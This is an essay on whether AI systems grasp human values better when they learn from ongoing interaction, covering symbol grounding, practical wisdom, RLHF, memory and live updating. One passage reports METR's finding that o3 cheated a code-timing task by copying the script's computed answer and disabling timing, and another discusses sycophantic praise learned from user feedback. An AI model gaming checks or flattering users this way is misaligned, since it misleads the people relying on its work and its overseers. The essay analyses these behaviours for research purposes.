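# Does learning from ongoing interaction change how well AI systems grasp human values?

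## What grasping a value means, and how AI systems go on learning

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one word fragment at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them for advice about work, money, marriage and children, where a good answer depends on what the person asking cares about. A model's information about human values comes mostly from a fixed collection of writing that its developers assembled before releasing it. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that this is enough. They point out that people come to understand values by living among others and seeing how others react to what they do. Others reply that writing already contains most of what a learner needs, and that a system that keeps learning from its users will mainly learn to please them.

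Both sides may be right about something, since "grasping a value" can mean at least three things and "learning from interaction" rather more.

### Predicting, applying, being guided

In the least demanding sense, a system grasps a value if it can predict how people would judge a given situation. Researchers test this ability more than any other. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) criticises existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether a model's verdicts match human ones, and *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that the test cases tend to come with their moral features already pointed out.

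A system can predict verdicts on familiar cases and still misapply the value in a new one. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities set out this difficulty in a *Nature* paper, which UAB Reporter (2026) describes with help from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. Language models have in effect memorised the moral test questions that experts have written, along with commentary on the answers, so a model's right answer to one of them is weak evidence that it grasps the value. The researchers want new cases with details that testers can vary. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it covers for a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A system that applies the value correctly should change its answer when testers add the party, but not when they change the day. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term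 "facsimile problem" for what such tests need to catch, which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

How well a model seems to apply values also depends on what testers ask it to do. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) returned to a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes. Three leading models had scored between 68% and 72% when they discussed the dilemmas. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own marking schemes, the models' schemes covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. Part of the gap is harmless, since a good answer to a dilemma does not include every consideration. But the gap also means that a model can list considerations it leaves out of its advice.

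In the third and most demanding sense, the value has to guide what the system does. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes a case of the first ability without the third. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model from that year, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring script would time the program and check its output against a correct answer. The code o3 wrote skipped the computation. It searched the running script for the answer the script had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step needed for accurate timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

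An earlier program that cheated at the video game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it failed for lack of understanding. That can't explain o3's cheating. Still, o3 may have considered the user's wishes only when asked about them, and not while writing the code. METR has some evidence against this. When it added explicit instructions not to cheat on a different task, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. But METR allows that o3 may have treated the tests as a game in which finding loopholes was part of the challenge, and on some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted. So the case proves that a system can have one of the two abilities without the other, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

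An older debate lies behind this distinction, and *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* presents it as an exchange. One side observes that language models came to understand common sense rather easily, and says that people who had predicted trouble should take note. In the essay's paraphrase, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them.

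Broader tests find a looser version of the same gap. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, had models state their values, reason about a situation and then write what they would say in it, across 4,941 scenarios. Their dialogue often departed from those values, even after explicit reasoning. People show a gap too. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people and models a standard values questionnaire and then a series of practical dilemmas. The correlation between stated and enacted values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

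### Everyone's values and one person's

The same experiment also bears on a second distinction, between people's average priorities and those of individuals. Huang and colleagues took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and offered several possible actions for each, with every action expressing one of ten basic values such as security, achievement or benevolence. Ten models from American and Chinese companies chose the values in almost exactly the same proportions, and their pattern matched the human average with a correlation of 0.99. Correlations between individual participants, however, ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so some pairs of people had close to opposite priorities.

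The sample was small (47 Americans), but the arithmetic point does not depend on its size. A model that reproduces the average perfectly will serve some people well and others badly, and it cannot learn which sort of person is asking from more text about people in general. That information has to come from the person, who may give it in a short sentence such as "I'm vegetarian". Interaction is most obviously useful when people cannot or do not state what they care about, because a system then has to infer it from their choices and reactions.

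### How a model learns, before release and after

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a vast, fixed collection of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make such predictions slightly better. After pretraining alone, a model can continue an argument for almost any moral position, because the text includes arguments for most of them.

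Post-training shapes this into an assistant, using examples of good answers, ratings and rewards. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters look at two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving every response a score. On the usual assumption, raters choose response A over response B with probability

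1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that raters pick A about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. What the language model learns from at this stage is a prediction of what raters would like, mistakes in the prediction included.

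Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, describes the resulting model as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training. The model can still adapt within a conversation, which is called in-context adaptation. For example, a user who asks for blunter answers gets them, because the request is now part of the text that the model is continuing. By itself, this adaptation ends when the conversation does.

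Stored memory lets an AI system carry information from one conversation into later ones. The program around the model keeps notes and adds them to the model's input, without changing its weights. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT mainly saved what users told it to remember. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that compiles notes from past conversations. The 2026 version also revises the notes as time passes, so a note about a user's upcoming trip to Singapore later describes it as a past trip. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, adherence to users' preferences in OpenAI's internal tests rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI's examples of preferences are things like a vegetarian diet or a liking for quiet restaurants. This kind of memory is separate from training, although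 OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company may also use personal users' chats and remembered details to improve its models if a setting allows it.

Live updating means changing a system based on its interactions while people are using it. The mild form is stored memory, while the strong form changes the model's weights for every user at once. In March 2026 the software company Cursor described doing the latter with Composer, its model for writing and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks for regressions on a set of tests, and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor already trained Composer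 in simulated coding environments, but it added training on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Continual learning is the wider term for any learning from a stream of new experience that neither restarts training from the beginning nor destroys what the system could do before. The second condition is difficult to meet because a neural network stores its abilities in shared weights, so training on something new can overwrite the weights an old ability depended on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In language models, it appears as a loss of general knowledge and reasoning skill after further training on a narrow set of data, according to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the standard remedies, which are to mix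 old examples back in, penalise changes to important weights, or give new tasks fresh capacity. All of them give up some ability to learn new things in order to preserve old abilities. Values are presumably no safer from forgetting than anything else a model learns. If one round of training taught a model to correct its users' mistakes, a later round that never rewarded correction could weaken the habit.

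### Interactive, embodied, continual, live

Arguments that AI needs "experience" often fail to distinguish four properties of learning. Learning is interactive if the system learns from people's responses to its own actions, rather than from records of what others did. It is embodied if the system senses and acts through a body, and live if it happens while the system is in use. The fourth property, continual learning, is defined above.

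Any of these can occur without the others. RLHF is interactive, since raters respond to the model's own answers, but developers ordinarily finish it before release. A model that trains on fresh news reports every month learns continually, and a robot that teaches itself to walk in an empty workshop learns with a body, but neither interacts with people. An assistant that notes down "I'm vegetarian" is updating live, but from a user's statement rather than from anyone's reaction to what it did. Composer's training is interactive and live, and also continual as long as the regression checks hold, but it involves no body. Philosophical arguments about grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it is about, often concern the body, and a conclusion about bodies would not show that a chatbot gains anything from nightly updates.

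### The business plan

Suppose a user is about to leave a salaried job to start a company and asks an assistant to review the business plan. The plan is weak because it gives no evidence that customers will come. The assistant can praise it or say, kindly, that the figures are unsupported. The user would enjoy the praise and give it a thumbs-up, but if they reflected before resigning, they would have wanted candour.

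Praising the business plan here would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates echoing a user's false claim from heavily praising the user, and it examines only cases in which the model answers correctly when the question is neutrally worded. That restriction is also useful for the business plan, because an assistant that cannot identify the plan's flaws is failing to apply a standard, while one that lists them for a stranger but praises the plan to its owner is in the same position as o3.

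Research supports the assumption that the user enjoys praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. Reward models can learn this preference from people. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evaluations in which both people and reward models sometimes preferred polished, agreeable answers to correct but disagreeable ones. A systematic gap between the reactions a system trains on and what people value on reflection is called feedback distortion.

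The thumbs-up is still accurate evidence that this user likes praise. A system that learns this will predict the next thumbs-up better, but it may serve the user worse. The delay before feedback arrives is also a problem. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets a programmer's response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but it may take a year to find out whether a business plan was any good, and the assistant will probably never receive that information.

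### A fair comparison

To test whether interaction itself improves a system's grasp of values, an experimenter would need to train two copies of one model on the same data with the same computing power. The first copy would learn from people's responses to its own actions. The second would train on transcripts of those same conversations, including people's reactions, and so would learn from records of the first copy's actions rather than its own.

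As the two systems diverge, the transcripts will resemble the second system's own behavior less and less. Cursor faces a similar problem with Tab, its code-completion model, because the training method only works on actions from the version currently in training. After every update, Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new responses, which takes one and a half to two hours. The experiment would measure how much this mismatch hinders learning about values. Ordinary product tests cannot measure this because they compare an updated model with its predecessor, and the updated model has had more data and more training as well as more contact with people.

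The experimenter would then have to score the three abilities separately, on cases new to both systems, for both widely shared values and those of particular people. The experimenter could not use thumbs-up counts as the measure, since the first system has trained on them. For the business plan, someone would have to ask the user, well after the pleasure of being praised had faded, which of the two reviews was more useful.

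## Arguments that understanding values takes experience

An experiment like that is worth running only if there is some reason to expect the two copies to differ. Philosophers offered reasons long before anyone could build either copy, and AI researchers have since added their own. Some argue that words mean nothing to a learner that has never encountered the things they stand for. Others argue that good judgement about people comes only with practice, or that a system has to take part in the world as well as read about it. "Experience" and "understanding" mean different things in different arguments, so an objection that defeats one argument may not affect the others.

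### Words without a world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word would only lead to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, because they know from their own lives what sort of thing people write about. Harnad thought a learner with no first language could not do it at all. He added in a footnote that the task would be just as impossible with all of Chinese literature available.

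Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and his remedy was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. Suppose a learner can recognise horses and stripes by sight, so that its words "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in the senses. If it then hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from the words that define it, so only some of a learner's words need a direct connection to the senses.

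The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated the problem for language models with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that answer used to follow messages with similar wording. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

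The octopus praises the catapult in the same way that a flattering assistant praises a weak business plan, but for a different reason. It has no means of telling a good catapult from a bad one. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that speakers use them to convey, or M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intentions. To understand an expression is to recover the intention behind it. The octopus has seen a great many members of E and none of I. Their argument, applied to values, has this shape:

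1. A word means something to a learner only if the learner can connect it with what people use it to talk about.
2. Text contains words and their relations to other words, and nothing that would make this connection.
3. A language model learns only from text.
4. So a language model does not know what "cruel" means, however well it uses the word.

The symbol grounding problem is still taught. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents text as ungrounded in the same way as Harnad's symbols.

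Premise 3 is no longer true of the assistants people use. This matters because Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that go beyond the words. They mention records of conversations that also show whether the exchange succeeded, including signs such as emotional stress or where the listener was looking. Ratings of a chatbot's answers look like data of this kind, though they contain little detail. So on their view, contact with people could supply part of what text lacks, without the system needing a body.

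Bender and Koller also argue that a model that had read all the world's Java programs, but never run one, could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes tests, which state what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller concede that these would give partial grounding to a learner equipped to interpret them, and this concession bears on premise 2. Ordinary writing about people often records an action together with the reaction to it, much as a test pairs an input with an output. An example is "He read her diary aloud at dinner, and she didn't speak to him for a year." Text may therefore contain more evidence about cruelty than about physical objects such as coconuts.

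*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) attacks premise 2 more directly. People learn language from sound waves, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Similarly, a model that trains on strings of words may come to represent whatever produced the strings. Some evidence suggests that this happens with colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3, a text-only model, some colour names paired with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen. It could then produce fairly good numbers for names that it had not seen paired. The model's colour words seem to be related to one another in roughly the way the colours are. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this is enough for meaning, because with some ingenuity one can find a matching structure between almost any two sets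 of things.

A bolder reply rejects premise 1. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. He is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but his use of "Peano" still refers to Peano, even though his one substantial belief about the man is false. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to those who can. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related point about Napoleon and electrons, which people discuss without having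 encountered either.

Luke succeeds in talking about Peano while knowing next to nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model may be in the same position, though they say they have no decisive argument that it belongs to the community in the right way. Even if it does, it could succeed in talking about cruelty while knowing next to nothing about it, and still apply the word badly.

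Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some tie to the world is necessary but deny that it has to come through the senses. They separate five things that researchers call grounding: a representation's tie to things in the world, to the senses, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, and to a store of facts. They argue that only the first answers Harnad's question, because the others link one representation to another. To show that rich sensory data would not guarantee this tie, they imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to continue the recordings. The model would know a great deal about sights and movements, but like a language model it would learn from records of other people's lives.

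In their view, a model needs a causal link to things in the world and a standard by which it can be wrong about them. The link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because others have told them about it. The standard is harder to get, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word, but they think RLHF can provide it. When raters reward truthful answers, training gives the model the function of describing the world correctly, so a false answer fails by that standard.

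This reply gives interaction a larger role than the others do, because on this view people's responses to the model's answers help give its words their meaning. But raters can only reward what seems true or helpful to them. If they regularly favored praise for weak business plans, then by the same reasoning one function of the assistant's reviews would be to please, and a flattering review would count as a success.

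Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would give itself away. When they tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. A defender of the argument can still say that the models produce the right words without meaning anything by them. Harnad allowed for this, since he said that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, and that a program that performs well without it does not need it. But then the argument is no longer a reason to expect that a model will misjudge what is cruel.

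### "Red", "cruel" and "fair"

To find out how much of this matters for values, we can follow Harnad's zebra example, break a value word into simpler concepts and check whether any of them need the senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) roughly sorts concepts in this way by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that can reason but has never had any senses. He thinks it could understand arithmetic, logic, causes and the idea of another mind, but could not fully possess the concepts "red", "loud" or "painful". If it could also read and write, it could do much more, including think about particular people and learn scientific laws from others. Its concept of red would still be second-hand, like that of Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

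A pure thinker seems able to understand fairness. Suppose two people do the same work and one gets half the pay, for no reason that anyone can give. The unfairness lies in the relation between work and pay, which involves no colour or sound. People disagree about which differences between workers would justify unequal pay, but they argue about this in words.

"Cruel" is less straightforward. A cruel act makes someone suffer, and the person doing it either doesn't care or enjoys it. A pure thinker could probably understand not caring, but suffering is close to "painful", which Chalmers groups with "red". So a reader without senses would understand one part of "cruel" only second-hand, while perhaps no part of "fair" would be second-hand.

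In another way, "cruel" depends less on the senses than "red" does. An observer often can't tell whether an act is cruel just by watching, because a surgeon and a torturer may make the same cut. They differ in why they cut and whether the person being cut agreed, and the observer usually learns this by asking.

It is not obvious that the second-hand part of a model's understanding limits it much in practice. Chalmers suspects that if Mary were an ideal reasoner, leaving her room might not enable her to answer any question about red that she couldn't answer before. Language models are not ideal reasoners, but he also notes that the text-only and image-capable versions of GPT-4 typically got equal or very similar scores on standardised tests such as law exams. Law exams test little of what someone understands about cruelty, but if reasoning about people's affairs required seeing things, we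 would expect a bigger difference in scores.

The grounding argument concerns a system's ability to predict and apply values, not whether those values guide what it does. It is most plausible where a judgement depends on how something feels. It gives only limited support to learning from users, since a camera would address Harnad's worry about "red" better than a year of conversation would.

### Judgement that comes with practice

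In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people can be gifted mathematicians but do not have practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do. He explains that practical wisdom concerns particular situations as well as general truths, and that people learn about particulars through experience, which takes time. Mathematics is abstract, so a clever boy can master it early. Aristotle adds that in subjects whose first principles come from experience, the young say the words without conviction, a description that critics could apply to language models.

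A modern version of the argument might run:

1. Acting well requires judging particular situations, and no set of rules lists in advance which features of a situation will matter.
2. People acquire this judgement only by acting, seeing what follows, and caring how it turns out.
3. A model that has read about other people's actions has done none of these things.
4. So it can know a great many truths about values and still lack practical wisdom.

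The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart gave premise 2 its most detailed defence in the early 1990s. They had studied how people become good at chess and driving, and thought that ethical skill develops in the same way. A beginner follows a rule such as "never lie", later learns exceptions, and eventually, as an expert, responds to each situation without consulting rules. The brothers argued that to become an expert, a person must be able to feel satisfaction or regret at how an action turned out.

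Premise 1 is a good objection to AI programs that ran on explicit rules, which Hubert Dreyfus had long criticised. It applies less well to language models, which learn patterns from an enormous number of examples and so are closer to the Dreyfuses' description of the expert than of the beginner. A related complaint is that such models lack bodily know-how, but Chalmers mentions recent work in which brief extra training was enough to adapt a text model's internal representations for controlling action.

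Premise 2 is easier to attack, because people learn much of their morality from others, including parents who warn them and friends who confide their mistakes. A reader who has never married can learn from *Middlemarch* how two people with good intentions make each other miserable. Aristotle's young man lacks knowledge of particulars because he hasn't lived long enough to gain it, but a language model has read about more marriages, quarrels and bankruptcies than anyone could live through.

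Defenders of the premise can reasonably answer that a story's writer has already decided what to mention. When a novelist writes that a guest's smile stiffened after a remark, the reader knows the remark hurt, but at a real dinner people have to notice the smile themselves. Kilov and colleagues point out that moral tests for language models also select the relevant details in advance. Text may therefore be better at teaching what follows from such details than at teaching a learner to notice them.

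The difficulty also arises when the relevant information is in writing. Suppose the founder with the weak business plan mentions, in the middle of a long message about suppliers, that her husband lost his job in March. An adviser with good judgement would see that this changes how much risk the family can take. An assistant has access to the same sentence, so if it overlooks the point, the reason is not that it can't see.

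The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that there is also a gap between knowing a moral truth and understanding it. Her example is Eleanor, who hears from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong and believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but Eleanor may be unable to explain why, or to work out what would follow if the facts were a little different. Hills thinks understanding consists of those abilities.

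This distinction suggests a limit to what a model gets from memorising verdicts. However, it doesn't support premise 2, because nothing on Hills's list obviously requires practice. A person could learn to give reasons and apply them to new cases without practical experience. Language models also differ from Eleanor, who has the verdict without the explanation. They readily produce explanations, but it is unclear whether these have anything to do with their verdicts. Changing one detail of a case at a time, as with the spouse and the surprise party, is a fair test of Hills's kind of understanding in both people and models.

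Much of the remaining argument concerns motive. Regret shows a person that something went wrong and makes them unwilling to do it again. A written account can also show what went wrong, but it is usually much less effective at making someone unwilling to repeat it. OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could identify its cheating as contrary to the user's wishes, so more information about those wishes might not have helped. Training on the system's own conduct might have, because it changes what the system tends to do. Aristotle similarly held that people become just by doing just things. The argument from practice is therefore more convincing about being guided by a value than about applying it.

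### Harm and being hurt

Some people go further and claim that only a being that can be hurt understands harm. A person who has burned a hand knows something about burns that no description conveys. A language model has no body to injure, no savings to lose and nobody to miss, so they argue that it does not really grasp its own statement that a remark would hurt someone.

Chalmers's view of "painful" gives some support to this argument from vulnerability. The argument doesn't require having suffered every kind of harm, which nobody has. A doctor who treats kidney stones without having had one has still been in pain from other causes and can extend that idea, much as someone who knows horses and stripes can form the idea of a zebra. A language model would have no pain of its own to start from.

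But people can be harmed without feeling pain, as when someone is slandered and never hears of it. If the founder resigns because of false praise, she is worse off from that day, even though she may feel wonderful. To see this, an adviser needs to know what she has at stake, and it hardly matters whether the adviser has ever been hurt. The argument is strongest for harms that are largely a matter of how they feel, such as humiliation or grief. But people have written about those feelings at great length, and a reader can learn from that writing which remarks humiliate.

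A reader may not, however, acquire any reluctance to make such remarks. Perhaps this is what people mean when they say that a model doesn't "really" grasp harm. If so, their argument is about being guided by a value, and it assumes that a creature that knows what pain is like will mind causing it. But a torturer knows what pain is like and uses that knowledge in his work, so the capacity to be hurt is not enough to make someone considerate. It is harder to say whether that capacity is necessary. People born unable to feel pain offer a partial test, as blind people do for whether understanding "red" requires sight.

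Live updating would not address the argument from vulnerability, because a thumbs-down can change a model's weights without the model suffering. People who accept the argument should expect contact with users to make a difference to a system's grasp of harm only if the system can itself be hurt.

### Taking part

Some AI researchers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons, with less interest in feeling. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn predominantly from the results of their own actions. Both are known for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain rewards. Their main concern is capability, because a system that imitates people, they say, cannot discover what people have not discovered. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand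 formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

Silver and Sutton's criticism of human ratings bears directly on values. They call ordinary RLHF ratings "prejudgement" because raters judge an answer, such as a cake recipe or business advice, before anyone has acted on it. They would rather train AI on reports from people who have eaten the cake than on an expert's guess from reading the recipe.

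Applied to values, the argument assumes that records and ratings contain only what people have already noticed, and that some of what matters in dealing with people shows up only in the consequences of what a system does to them. If both are true, a system that never observes those consequences will miss something. Silver and Sutton say that such a system becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They suggest that a system trained on expert opinion 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. The example could be extended to morals, since a system that had read only the literature of a slaveholding society might accept slavery.

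The comparison with science and mathematics is weaker here. A proof checker gives the same result whoever uses it, and an experiment can show that everyone was wrong. It is less clear what could provide a similar check in ethics. Silver and Sutton say that a system could recognise when its behaviour causes concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change course. In a slaveholding society, a system would see the slaves' distress, but it would also see their owners' dissatisfaction whenever it tried to help the slaves. It could not learn from observation alone whose reaction should count.

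Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes health measures and exam results, but also profit, visits and likes. A like is a real consequence of an answer, but rewarding likes would teach an assistant to praise the founder's plan. As a safeguard, they propose a system with two levels. The lower level pursues a combination of measurable signals, and the upper level adjusts that combination according to what users say about the results. They compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming them, and they acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. A blog post, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that Silver and Sutton never explain which observations should become rewards or which should win when two conflict. In the founder's case, her pleasure today conflicts with her bank balance next year. If the upper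 level aims for her satisfaction, the system has a reason to wrongly favor her pleasure today.

Another objection to the premise about records is that text is full of other people's reports of consequences, so a system may not have to make every mistake itself. New situations are an exception. Before chatbots existed, nobody could write from experience about how months of conversation with one affect a lonely teenager, and a model could only have guessed, however much it had read. But once somebody has observed the effects and written them down, the next model can learn about them by reading. So new moral knowledge may depend on some interaction without requiring every system to interact. Individual users remain an exception, because nobody has written about them.

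Silver has since founded a company that is pursuing an extreme version of this idea. According to Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a note from one of its investors, the company wants to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Such a system would have to learn for itself that people resent lies, presumably by lying to people and seeing how they react.

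In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make a complaint much like Silver and Sutton's but propose almost the opposite remedy. They argue that empathy, trust and reciprocity come from taking part in exchanges with others, whereas pretraining only shows a model countless conversations and quarrels. Developers add values after pretraining, when the model already has most of its skills, and other people can remove those values fairly easily. Aydin and colleagues want values to be present from the start, so that a model cannot readily use its skills without them.

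To do this, they would rewrite the training text. Before the opening of *Moby Dick*, for example, the model would read a line in which a first-person speaker says they are reading *Moby Dick* today. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple definitions of honesty would come early in training and hard dilemmas late. An existing model would do the rewriting, because there is too much text for people to rewrite. The new model would learn to predict these scripted conversations. Aydin and colleagues say explicitly that they are not proposing to train models in live dialogue from the beginning.

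A model that predicts a script in which "I" talks to a grandfather is still learning from a record, without talking to anyone or seeing how they react. Such scripts should fail if values come only from taking part. If they work, participation was never necessary, and what matters is the point of view from which the text is written. Aydin and colleagues might reply that a first-person script is the closest thing to participation that pretraining allows. That is reasonable, but they would be conceding that scripts are a substitute. They offer the proposal as something to consider and report no experiment. It is aimed at the third ability, being guided by values, and gives no reason to learn from users.

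### What each argument predicts

All these arguments have versions that an experiment could count against, although the experiments would look quite different.

| Argument | Abilities at stake | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Predicting and applying | Text-only models do worse on "cruel" than on "fair", and adding senses narrows the gap | No gap, or a gap that senses leave unchanged |
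| Practice | Applying and being guided | Models judge well when a case states what matters and badly when they have to notice it; practice helps more than further reading | Reading alone closes the gap |
| Vulnerability | Mainly being guided | Systems that cannot be hurt stay careless of harm under pressure, however much they know about it | Such a system reliably avoids harm, even at a cost to its task |
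| Learning from consequences | Predicting and applying, for new situations and individual users | A system that observes the results of its actions pulls ahead of one that learns from records and ratings | The second system keeps up, even where nobody has yet written about the situation |
| Model raising | Being guided | Values from first-person text survive later training better than values that developers add at the end | They wear off just as easily |

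The table omits one version of the grounding argument, which is that a model could give all the right answers and still mean nothing by them. If that were so, no test of the model's behaviour would reveal it.

The prediction about practice is fairly easy to test. An experimenter could write pairs of conversations that contain the same facts, with the husband's lost job in the opening line of one and in the middle of details about suppliers in the other. A model that gives sound advice only in the first conversation can apply the value but has trouble noticing when it applies. To find out whether practice fixes this, the experimenter would need the two copies from the fair comparison above. Testing the prediction about consequences requires the same two copies and feedback that arrives late enough to include the consequences. Otherwise the interactive copy would also learn from judgements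 made before the consequences were known, only from users instead of paid raters.

Model raising could be tested without users. A developer would train several small models, one on ordinary text and another on the same text rewritten in the first person, and then try to train the honesty out of each. But rewriting changes more than the point of view. The kind grandfather adds moral commentary that the original page on forestry lacked, and a careful rewriter would probably leave out some of the nastier material. A third model should therefore be trained on text with the same additions and omissions, but in the third person. If its honesty lasted as long as the first-person model's, the improvement would be due to the better content rather than the first person.

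## What human learners show about experience and live contact

Human learners provide evidence on some of these predictions. A few people are born without an experience that the arguments treat as essential, such as seeing colours or feeling pain, so researchers can check what they understand without it. Psychologists can also let one child play with an adult while another watches a recording of that adult, which resembles the comparison between two copies of a model.

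### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought someone who had only heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact, but might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what people blind from birth know about how animals look. Twenty blind and 20 sighted participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Kim and colleagues compared how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. The two groups' patterns correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

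Blind and sighted participants agreed most about animals' shape and least about their colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly from sighted people's descriptions, they should do best on colour, which is easier to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with a word or two, and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and varied. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. This works well for birds, but half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference is occasionally more accurate than looking. Sharks' scales are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have them, compared with 20% of the sighted.

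Blind people can't work out an animal's colour from the kind of animal it is, so somebody has to mention it, and people have little reason to tell each other that polar bears are white. In a published reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) used an analysis of large collections of text to argue that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals.

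Blind people nevertheless understand a good deal about colour. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite earlier work in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. But a 2021 study of 20 blind and 19 sighted adults found that both groups thought two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, since a stop sign's colour matters to its purpose. Barratt, who summarised the study for the British Psychological Society (BPS), adds that the blind participants could reason in this way about completely unfamiliar objects.

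Hauptman and colleagues then asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various objects have. Both groups guessed that a fairy-tale book has more colours than an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. On average, a blind participant's guesses correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants.

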